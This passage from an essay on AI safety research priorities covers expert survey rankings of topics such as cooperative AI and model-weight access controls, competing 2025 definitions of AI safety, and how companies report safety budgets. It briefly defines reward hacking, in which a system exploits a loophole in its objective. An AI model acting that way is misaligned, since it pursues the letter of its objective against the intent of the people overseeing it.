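| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 64 | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 9.80 |

The experts seem to have cared much more about measuring and preventing trouble between agents than about designing ways for them to cooperate. But some work falls under both. CoopEval measures how cooperative agents are, which is part of the sub-area ranked seventh, and also covers contracts between agents, which are part of the one ranked 56th. A funder therefore can't tell from the survey whether experts would have ranked it near the top or near the bottom.

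The survey's ratings for cooperative AI also reverse those Hendrycks and Mazeika gave in 2022. They considered it very important but hard to make progress on, while the survey's raters thought progress fairly likely but the problem only moderately important. Different definitions may explain part of this, since the 2022 ratings were about existential risk. The low ratings are still notable because people who choose to rate a field usually have some interest in its success.

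With so few raters, the exact ranks mean little. If one of the four people who rated the importance of peer incentives had scored it two points higher, the topic would have risen from 56th to 44th. O'Brien and colleagues told readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. The survey also ended before the jump in AI hacking ability in 2026, which might have raised the score for threat detection.

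The survey's list did not include forecasting tools for governments. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and sociotechnical work and favored work on or close to the model. Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, 84% specialized in machine learning or computing and only 7% in public policy. The survey therefore doesn't show what experts think of these forecasting tools.

Four raters gave access controls for model parameters an average of 4.75 for importance, one of the highest in the survey, but only 2.75 for tractability. They apparently agreed with supporters that model theft matters, but doubted that $10 million would do much about it.

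### The word and the money

Respondents could rank all of this work without deciding whether to call it AI safety. People disagree about the label largely because they define AI safety differently, and recent definitions vary greatly in which work they include.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from philosophers' fears about superintelligence to an influential list of five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective. The main kinds of work in this account are alignment, control and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). AIDA and the forecaster do not obviously fit this account.

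*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as an AI system's property of avoiding unintended harm. By that definition, stopping a thief is security, because the thief intends the harm. Agents that hurt their owners by failing to cooperate would still be a safety problem. Ren and colleagues instead counted only research goals that measurements can separate from general ability.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives the broadest definition, based on what concept would be best to have rather than how researchers use the word now. It counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems, including work on bias and privacy. A tool for forecasting border clashes would qualify only if it is meant to reduce harm that AI would help cause. Because the definition depends on what researchers intend, if two teams built identical detectors, only the one worried about AI attackers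 would be doing AI safety.

Choosing among these definitions doesn't settle how to spend money. AIDA can count as AI safety and still be a poor use of a safety grant, while a better vaccine may be an excellent use of a health budget without being AI safety. People who argue that cyberdefense "isn't really safety" often seem to mean that alignment needs the money more. That claim is worth debating directly, with estimates of what each project would achieve and who else would fund it.

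The argument about money also matters only when both kinds of work draw on the same budget. A bank that buys a better detector takes nothing away from alignment, but a company that has promised to spend a fixed share of its research budget on safety does if it fills that share with security products. The company could avoid much of the dispute by publishing separate figures for alignment, for protecting its own models and for products it sells to defenders. In the example at the start, the public would then see 40 people working on alignment and 60 on a product, instead of 100 working on "safety".
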